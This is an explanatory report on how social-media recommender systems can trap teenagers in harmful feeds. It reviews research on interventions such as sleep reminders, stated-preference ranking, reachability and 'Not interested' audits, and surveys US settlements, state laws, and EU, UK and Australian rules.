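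The fall in harmful films follows largely from the design, because the language model's assessments determined both what to penalise and what counted as harmful. The simulation also contains no feedback loop, because the researchers set the user's vulnerability by hand and the films do not affect it.

A real platform would have to infer a crisis from a user's behaviour. If one user in 100 is in crisis, and software flags 80% of those users and 5% of everyone else, only about 14% of the people it flags are in crisis. A false alarm would do little harm here, since the user would get *Toy Story* instead of a thriller, but a missed crisis would leave the feed unchanged. The rule also handles a survivor's account of self-harm poorly. If the account rates high on both risk and comfort, the two adjustments cancel out.

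### A reminder to go to sleep

A platform can also add a message to the feed instead of reordering what people see. The campaign mentioned earlier from *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* did this, and it backfired. In 2022, one of China's largest short-video platforms had 28 celebrities record clips telling viewers that it was late and time to sleep. For a randomly chosen 10% of users, the platform boosted these clips in the ranking between 1 and 5 a.m. until the user had received one. The campaign lasted about a week.

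The analysis covered 200,000 users, half of them from the treatment group. During the campaign, the treatment group used the app 14.75% *more* than the control group between 1 and 5 a.m., and 2.18% more overall. Only 18.5% of the treatment group had received a reminder, compared with 2.3% of the control group. Eight weeks later, the treatment group's late-night use was still 3.6% higher than the control group's.

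The paper's explanation is that the campaign revealed an interest in celebrities and related subjects that the recommender had underestimated. Games, anime and sport, which tend to appear in the same feeds as celebrity clips, then took up a larger share of the treatment group's recommendations, while news and books took up a smaller one. Use of live streams, which the campaign's ranking change did not cover, stayed the same.

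The random assignment makes the increase in use convincing, but the explanation is less certain. Over the next eight weeks, the share of games rose by 3.9% and that of celebrity entertainment by only 0.6%, which is odd if the system had discovered an interest in celebrities. The paper also points to a larger rise in celebrity clips among people who had previously seen a moderate number of them, but these differences were not statistically significant. It also can't fully rule out that the clips made people like the platform more.

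If the explanation is right, a safety message can become training data like any other clip. Watching a warning about extreme dieting to the end could lead the recommender to show someone more about dieting. A platform could guard against this by leaving views of warnings out of the training data. It would also need to follow the results for months, since the sleep reminder campaign would have looked like a success if judged by how many people saw it.

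### Ranking by what people say they want

A more basic change is to rank by people's stated wishes instead of their clicks. In the Twitter audit described earlier, such a feed was less angry but still contained many attacks on the other side. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* compared a feed that maximised engagement with feeds that young adults had arranged themselves. The participants' feeds resembled the engagement feed less than random orderings did, so participants tended to rank low what the engagement feed ranked high. The top of the engagement feed also prioritised engagement over trustworthiness. Both kinds of feed gave similar exposure to opposing views, which is some evidence against the idea that people given a choice will build their own echo chambers.

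The way users are asked what they want in a feed seems to matter. *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026) built feeds from interviews with users. Of those interviewed, 48% preferred the resulting feed, 29% preferred a baseline feed and 23% had no preference. Among users who instead described their wishes through a structured manual process, 33% preferred the resulting feed and 28% preferred the baseline, a difference that chance could explain.

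*Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) uses a survey of people's values to set the ranking weights. In its comparison with Twitter's engagement ranking, it takes roughly 270 tweets from the user's engagement feed, reorders them by those values and shows the top 20. A platform could add this step to its existing system fairly easily, but it can promote only posts that the engagement ranking has already selected.

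Ranking items by what users say they want weakens the loop when an impulsive click would otherwise count as a request for more. It helps much less once their wishes have changed. A 16-year-old who has come to love her dieting feed, for example, would ask for more of it. Most people also won't answer questions about their wishes every day, so a platform would probably have to predict their answers from their behaviour, which brings clicks back into the ranking.

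### Can any action get a user out?

A user who wants a different feed may find that nothing she does will produce it. *Recommendations and User Agency* (2019) studies this through reachability, which asks whether a user can change her ratings so that the system recommends a particular item. Curmei, Dean and Recht (2021), in *Quantifying Availability and Discovery in Recommender Systems via Stochastic Reachability*, extend the idea to systems that choose partly at random:

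reachability of an item = highest chance of a recommendation that any allowed actions can produce

The allowed actions might be changing five old ratings or rating the next five items. The measure needs no assumptions about how people behave, because it describes the best they could do. Someone who doesn't know which ratings to change will do worse.

Matrix factorisation can make it impossible for some items to rank first on their own, whatever the user's values. On the earlier feature for how strict a clip is about food, the meal plan has a value of 0.3 and tiny meals 0.9, while an ordinary running clip would have 0. Tiny meals score highest if the runner's value on this feature is positive, and the running clip scores highest if it is negative, so no value puts the meal plan alone at the top.

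Curmei and colleagues show that adding one number to each item's vector can fix this. They choose the number so that all item vectors have the same length, which here gives (0, 0.9) for the running clip, (0.3, 0.85) for the meal plan and (0.9, 0) for tiny meals. The user's vector also gets an extra number. It starts at zero, so the system's current predictions don't change, but her ratings can now change that number. If her vector reaches (0.3, 0.85), the meal plan scores 0.81, the running clip 0.77 and tiny meals 0.27.

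Reachability therefore doesn't have to reduce accuracy. However, the proof assumes that there are enough items to rate and that ratings can be any size. With a five-star scale or a like button, the runner may be unable to move her vector far enough.

Curmei and colleagues also audited two kinds of recommender on film ratings. Users had more influence over matrix factorisation than over a neighbourhood model, which scores an item by the user's ratings of similar items. In the neighbourhood model, strategically rating the items recommended next did little, because those items were all similar. Editing old ratings worked much better. If a real feed behaved like this, deleting part of her viewing history would help the runner more than reacting to each new clip.

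Giving users more influence over their recommendations can make those recommendations less stable. *A Unified Causal Framework for Auditing Recommender Systems for Ethical Concerns* (2024) found that matrix factorisation gave higher reachability than a recurrent neural network, but less stable recommendations. Reachability measures how likely a user can make the system to recommend an item she wants. Someone in a harmful feed also needs to know how far she can reduce the chance of seeing items she doesn't want.

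### Pressing "Not interested"

Tests of real controls come closer to answering that. In *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) audited TikTok's mobile app with artificial accounts that simulated an interest in cooking, fitness or sports betting. To compare different actions fairly, they cloned accounts. They copied one account's watch history and sent it to TikTok as if new accounts had watched the same videos. In a check of this method, the clones' feeds contained about as many cooking videos as the original's.

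The accounts first searched for their topic and watched 25 videos about it. They then went through 200 videos in the For You feed, watching those on the topic and skipping the rest. Cooking reached 44.5% of the feed, compared with 8.5% for accounts that skipped everything. Betting reached 44.5% and fitness 38%, compared with 1.5% each for accounts that skipped everything.

In a preliminary test with cooking videos, the clones then received another 200 videos. Cooking made up 30.5% of the feed for clones that kept watching it, 16% for those that skipped everything, and 4.75% for those that marked each cooking video "Not interested". The last figure was not significantly different from the share in a feed with no personalisation. At that rate, each account pressed the button only about ten times. These accounts watched each cooking video before marking it, so the button outweighed the viewing.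 That matters for someone like the runner, who may watch a clip to the end and then regret it.

In ten of 15 further runs, the "Not interested" button reduced exposure to the topic significantly more than skipping did. Kaplan and colleagues then had some accounts start watching the topic again. For accounts that had skipped it, the topic came back in 11 of the 15 runs, meaning that they saw significantly more of it than clones that kept skipping. For accounts that had used the button, it came back in five.

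The researchers call this a "relapse", but any feed that responds to viewing would show some of it. To test whether TikTok retains an old interest, they would need to compare these accounts with new ones that started watching the topic for the first time. Either way, a short lapse could set back a user who is trying to avoid a subject. Chase Nasca's feed showed him about 540 videos a day, so 200 videos can be less than half a day's viewing.

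*How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (2023) reached a similar result on YouTube. It compared ways of removing an unwanted subject from an artificial account's recommendations, and the "Not interested" button was clearly the most effective. But few people use the button, and many, as noted earlier, don't know what it is for. On TikTok, the button is hidden in the share menu or behind a long press.

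Many TikTok users report that the button doesn't work. Kaplan and colleagues think that both their results and these reports can be true, because a large reduction may still fall short of what people expect. The study's accounts had only one interest and marked every video they recognised as being about it, whereas a teenager might press the button twice, see another dieting clip and give up. The study didn't test self-harm or eating disorder content. If such videos made up 4.75% of a feed, there would still be nearly ten in every 200.

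### Controls for teenagers and a reset button

Teenagers have several other controls. The Annenberg School for Communication's *“Levers of Control” Teenagers Can Exercise Over Their Feeds on Social Media* (2026) describes a review by Cameron Moy, a doctoral student there, of the five platforms most popular with American teenagers: YouTube, TikTok, Instagram, Snapchat and Facebook. Moy found nine common types of control, but they are quite limited and differ widely between platforms. Moy adds that little is known about how platforms label content or how the tools change feeds. A dieting filter, for example, can only act on posts that the platform classifies as dieting content.

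Resetting the feed avoids the labelling problem, because it should discard everything the system has inferred about the user. New York State alleges that TikTok gave some users a reset button, "Algo Refresh", that did nothing. In an experiment, a dummy button could help separate the effect of the reset from the effect of believing in it. But a teenager who pressed it to get away from self-harm videos would keep getting them, and might conclude that nothing could change her feed. Users given the dummy button would bear that risk without knowing it, as with the safeguard that TikTok withheld from Nasca's account.

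Outsiders could look for dummy buttons by cloning an account, pressing reset on one copy and comparing the feeds. They would need many accounts, because the button may work for some users but not others. If a tenth of users had a dummy button, researchers would have to test 29 randomly assigned accounts to have a 95% chance of including at least one dummy button.

A reset that works clears the recommender's record of what a user watched but doesn't change the user's viewing habits. Kaplan and colleagues' new accounts reached 38% fitness content after only 25 videos from a search and 200 from the feed. If the teenager went back to watching dieting clips after a reset, her old feed could return within days.

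## What do laws and settlements require of recommenders?

Companies have mostly decided for themselves whether to let teenagers reset their recommendations and whether the reset works. Courts and legislators are now making some of these decisions. A rule can weaken the feedback loop if it changes what the recommender optimises, which behaviour it may learn from, what it may show, or how easily a user can leave the personalised feed. Many of the new rules only limit how long people can use an app or set a minimum age.

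### Meta's settlement

In August 2026 Meta settled with 52 attorneys general from US states, territories and the District of Columbia, who accused it of harming children through the design of Instagram and Facebook. Meta denied the allegations and admitted no wrongdoing. The agreement guarantees $12 billion, according to *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026). Roughly $5 billion more depends on whether TikTok, YouTube and Snap become subject to similar restrictions and payments.

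The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) puts the settlement at $17 billion and counts 51 attorneys general, while some news reports give a total of $18 billion. The larger sum appears to include a separate agreement with Texas, which AEI's *Meta’s Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* also covers.

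The deal needed a judge's approval. Its terms apply only in the US, and most last ten years. The table lists the main changes for users under 18. It draws on Bansal and Hendrix, *Time limits and a midnight cutoff* by Ortutay and Grantham-Philips (2026), and a summary by EPIC, a privacy group.

| Change | Default | What it affects |
|---|---|---|
| Two-hour daily limit | On, and only a parent can lift it | Time |
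| No access from midnight to 6 a.m. | On | Time |
| No notification alerts in school hours | On | Time |
| Hidden like and reaction counts | On | Social reward |
| Ban on filters that imitate cosmetic surgery | Always applies | What users see and post |
| Chronological, non-personalised feed | Off unless a teenager or parent chooses it | What the feed responds to |
| No autoplay | Off unless a teenager or parent chooses it | Whether the next video starts by itself |

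The chronological feed is the only item in the settlement that takes a teenager out of the recommender's feedback loop, and it is optional. Josh Golin, who runs the child safety group Fairplay, told Ortutay and Grantham-Philips that the settlement should have turned recommendation algorithms off by default. Instagram's experience with its "take a break" reminder supports his objection. Very few teenagers used the reminder when they had to switch it on themselves, and in 2024 the company turned it on for them by default, though they could still swipe it away.

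A teenager who chooses the chronological feed keeps the accounts she follows, as users did in the experiment on X. If the runner already follows the athlete, the athlete's clips about tiny meals will still reach her. The change would mainly protect her from similar clips by strangers.

An independent auditor, approved by both Meta and a committee of up to six attorney general offices, will check whether Meta keeps to the agreement. The auditor can examine Meta's systems, raw data and internal documents. If the auditor finds a serious weakness, Meta must draw up a plan to correct it, but the auditor's recommendations are otherwise not binding. Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a non-profit, told Bansal and Hendrix that the states would apparently have to keep the reports confidential. Parents and outside researchers may therefore never learn whether the changes worked.

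Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineering director who testified against the company, objects that the agreement "allows Meta to define harm". This is a serious weakness because much harmful material breaks no rule. An auditor could confirm that Meta had made every listed change even if the recommender kept filling a feed with permitted dieting clips.

### What fits into two hours

Suppose the runner watches for three hours a day and a fifth of her feed is about eating less, so she sees 36 minutes of that content. A two-hour limit would cut this to 24 minutes, which may well do her some good, but the share would still be a fifth. The limit also gives the recommender less behaviour to learn from each day, but it doesn't change how the recommender uses that behaviour.

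A feed can change a great deal within a daily allowance of two hours. The accounts posing as 13-year-old boys on TikTok scrolled for no more than two hours in total, so everything they saw would fit into one day's allowance.

A limit on one company's apps also leaves teenagers free to use other companies' apps. Meta (2026) argues that the protections "will only be truly effective if we work with our peers", meaning TikTok and YouTube. Meta has a commercial reason to say so, because a teenager who reaches the limit on Instagram can keep scrolling elsewhere. If the rivals accept similar terms, Meta must tighten its daily limit, lengthen the night block and pay the additional money. The states therefore have a financial reason to pursue Meta's competitors.

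### The other American cases

Two juries had ruled against Meta before the settlement. In March 2026, a New Mexico jury in a child safety case ordered it to pay $375 million for breaking the state's consumer protection law. A day later, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in a case brought by a young woman who said their apps had harmed her as a child, and awarded her $6 million. The companies said they would appeal. A third jury began hearing claims by California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey in August, but the settlement ended that trial less than ten days after it began, without a verdict. The settlement leaves claims by individuals and school districts in place.

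Damages can make harmful design expensive, but they do not require a company to rank videos in any particular way. The cases focus on design partly because Section 230, a US law from 1996, generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post. Time limits and like counts are easier to separate from users' posts than a recommender is, which may help explain why so much of the settlements is about them.

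TikTok settled with Alabama in September 2026, shortly before a trial. *TikTok settles lawsuit with Alabama for at least $100 million* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the state could receive up to $183.8 million more if enough other states reach qualifying settlements in time. Teenagers in Alabama will be able to choose a non-personalised feed, but as with Meta, the personalised feed stays on unless somebody turns it off. Teenagers will also get a two-hour limit, a block from midnight to 6 a.m., and prompts to pause after 15, 60 and 90 minutes of continuous use.

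More than a dozen states have sued TikTok. New York's case could test the recommender more directly, because it now covers TikTok's decision to withhold a safeguard against repetitive content from a tenth of its US users as an experiment. *TikTok Accused by NY of Running Secret Safety Tests on Teens* (Carville and Mekelburg, 2026) reports that New York's attorney general, Letitia James, added the allegation in October. She argues that TikTok made those users' experience "less safe by design". TikTok confirmed in a court filing that some users may keep the original version during a test, but denied that this makes the platform less safe for them. If a court accepted James's argument, companies might have to treat a safety feature differently from an ordinary product change, though they would still need some way to measure whether it works.

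Evidence about how children use TikTok is in dispute. Law360's *NJ Says TikTok Is Withholding Key Child Usage Data* describes New Jersey's request for detailed engagement records, which the state calls essential to proving that TikTok's design harmed children. The state also accuses TikTok of contradicting itself about whether the data exist. Florida's claim, described in Law360's *Fla. AG Sues TikTok Over Minors' Access, 'Unsafe' Content*, concerns children's access to the app and what TikTok told consumers about it, so a win for Florida would not necessarily change how TikTok ranks content.

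### Feeds that are off by default

Some state laws go further than the settlements. California's Protecting Our Kids from Social Media Addiction Act, passed in 2024, prohibits platforms from giving minors an "addictive feed" without a parent's consent. The law defines the term broadly, as a feed that selects or orders posts using information about the user or the user's device. It makes some exceptions, such as for posts from accounts the user has asked to see. New York passed a similar law the same year.

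These laws change what the recommender may learn from and make the less personalised feed the default for children. In September 2025 a federal appeals court largely refused to block California's law after a challenge by NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Meta and Google.

The Kids Online Safety Act would set national rules requiring platforms to take reasonable care that their design features do not contribute to harms such as eating disorders and suicidal behaviour. It would also let minors opt out of personalised recommendations or limit the kinds they receive. The Senate passed the bill by 91 votes to 3 in July 2024, but the House did not vote on it before that Congress ended. Senators reintroduced it in 2025. About two months after Meta's settlement, nearly every state attorney general was still urging Congress to legislate on children's online safety, according to Law360's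 *State AGs Tell Congress $17B Meta Deal Didn't Go Far Enough*.

A duty of care could apply to what the ranking optimizes for, which an opt-out doesn't change. If a company knew that its ranking weights filled vulnerable teenagers' feeds with dieting clips, it would have to address the weights or explain why doing so would be unreasonable. But the duty is much vaguer than a two-hour limit, so its effect would depend heavily on how courts interpreted it.

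### Europe's duty to look for risks

Article 34 of the European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess "systemic risks" every year, including risks to minors and to people's physical and mental well-being. They must also consider how their recommenders contribute to these risks. Article 35 requires them to reduce the risks they find, and lists adapting the recommender as one way to do so. Fines can reach 6% of worldwide annual turnover.

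The Act doesn't specify what a recommender should maximise. A platform could respond to the same risk by changing the weights, demoting some videos or adding a reminder to take a break. But the platform must have an independent audit every year and publish the report, with confidential details removed. This gives outsiders more to check than Meta's American settlement appears to.

Under Article 38, these platforms must also offer both adults and children at least one version of each recommender that does not use profiling, which is the automated analysis of personal data to predict things such as a person's interests. The personalised feed can still be the default, as in Meta's settlement.

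A platform can offer a choice of feed and still make it hard to use. Facebook and Instagram returned users to the personalised feed after they had chosen another one, so someone trying to get away from a subject would see the old feed when she opened the app and have to switch again. In October 2025 an Amsterdam court, ruling on a claim by the digital rights group Bits of Freedom, ordered Meta to make the option of another feed easy to find and to keep the user's choice.

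The European Commission made its most direct criticism of a recommender in February 2026, in a preliminary finding against TikTok. It described the "highly personalised" recommender as part of an addictive design, along with infinite scroll, autoplay and notifications. In its view, TikTok had not properly assessed the harm these features could do, and users could dismiss the screen-time tools too easily. It suggested changing the recommender and improving screen-time breaks. TikTok rejected the finding. A preliminary finding doesn't establish a breach, and the company can respond to it.

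The Commission's 2025 guidelines on protecting minors address the loop more precisely, advising platforms to rely more on what children say they want than on what the platform observes them doing. If the runner watches an eating clip to the end and then marks it "Not interested", the platform should give more weight to the mark than to the viewing. This would help less with a teenager who has come to want the clips. The guidelines are not binding in themselves, but the Commission uses them to judge whether platforms comply with the Act.

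### Children's feeds in the UK

The UK's Online Safety Act is more specific about what a recommender may show. Ofcom, the communications regulator, has had codes of practice for protecting children in force since July 2025. Under these codes, services with risky recommenders should keep out of children's feeds material such as pornography and content that encourages suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. They should at least make other material, such as violent content, less prominent. The same applies to some content that shames people's bodies or dwells on depression, which platforms often allow. Larger services should also let children tell the recommender what they don't want.

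A company can depart from the codes if it meets the Act's duties in another way. Fines can reach £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

Of the measures here, these rules come closest to acting on the dieting feed, because they apply even if the teenager never asks for help. But they rely on classifiers, and a legal duty to filter does not by itself improve filters as weak as those in Meta's study of teenagers. The rules also apply mainly to individual items, so a run of 200 sad clips could pass if the software classified each one as acceptable. The requirement to make depressing content less prominent should reduce such runs.

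### Keeping children off

Since 10 December 2025, Australia has required major platforms to take reasonable steps to stop under-16s from holding accounts, or face fines of up to A$49.5 million. The government said in January 2026 that platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts.

That figure measures enforcement rather than harm. Some children had several accounts, and some may have opened new ones with a false age. Children can also watch some services without logging in, where the recommender lacks a long history of their viewing but can still respond to what they watch in that session. For a child who stays off the services, the law stops the loop completely until she turns 16, when she can join and get the same recommender as before.

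There is also little evidence that the British and European rules have changed what children see. In the November 2026 test with accounts posing as boys, five of the six saw a suicide or self-harm post. The UK and Ireland had at least one account each, so at least one account in a country where these rules apply must have seen such a post. The rules therefore did not prevent all exposure, but the test can't show whether they reduced it, because nobody ran the same test before they took effect.

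Regulators could learn more by having platforms introduce a change in stages, in random order, and publish what happened to children's feeds. Short delays would carry less risk than withholding a safeguard for months. The record of earlier tools shows why such tests are needed. Yaël Eisenstat of the Cybersafety Research Center told Ortutay and Grantham-Philips that her group had audited dozens of tools from Meta and other companies, and that most fell short.

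### Speech, privacy and useful recommendations

Opponents of these laws argue that ranking is speech. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the US Supreme Court indicated that the First Amendment protects a platform's choices about which posts to include and how to order them. But the majority expressly did not address feeds that respond only to users' behaviour and apply none of the platform's own standards. A company that defends its feed as giving people whatever they click on may therefore have a weaker claim that the feed is speech. Real feeds respond to users' behaviour, but platforms also demote and remove content under their own rules.

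These laws can also limit users' speech. The British duty covers content that encourages self-harm, not accounts of recovery, but a cautious company may filter out both. Many people who had self-harm posts removed by platforms said that the removal hurt them. The risk of a fine encourages such mistakes, because a regulator is more likely to notice a harmful video that stayed up than a helpful one that was filtered out.

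Age limits also require platforms to estimate the age of every user, including adults. Suppose 100 of 1,000 users are under 18, and software identifies 90 of them but also mistakes 5% of the adults for minors. The platform would restrict 135 people, including 45 adults who might have to supply a face scan or an identity document to regain normal access. Meta has agreed that if it removes someone for being under 13, it will also check the ages of that person's friends. A default that applied to everyone would avoid the need to estimate ages, but it would change the feed for adults who like the one they have.

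People would also lose something useful if personalisation stopped. Chronological feeds can carry more untrustworthy content, as Facebook's did in 2020. On a video app full of strangers' videos, a non-personalised feed has to choose them some other way, such as by popularity. That can favour sensitive material more than personalisation does, as happened in the offline test with content warnings. The runner might lose her stretching tutorials and still see the athlete's tiny meals if enough other people had watched them.
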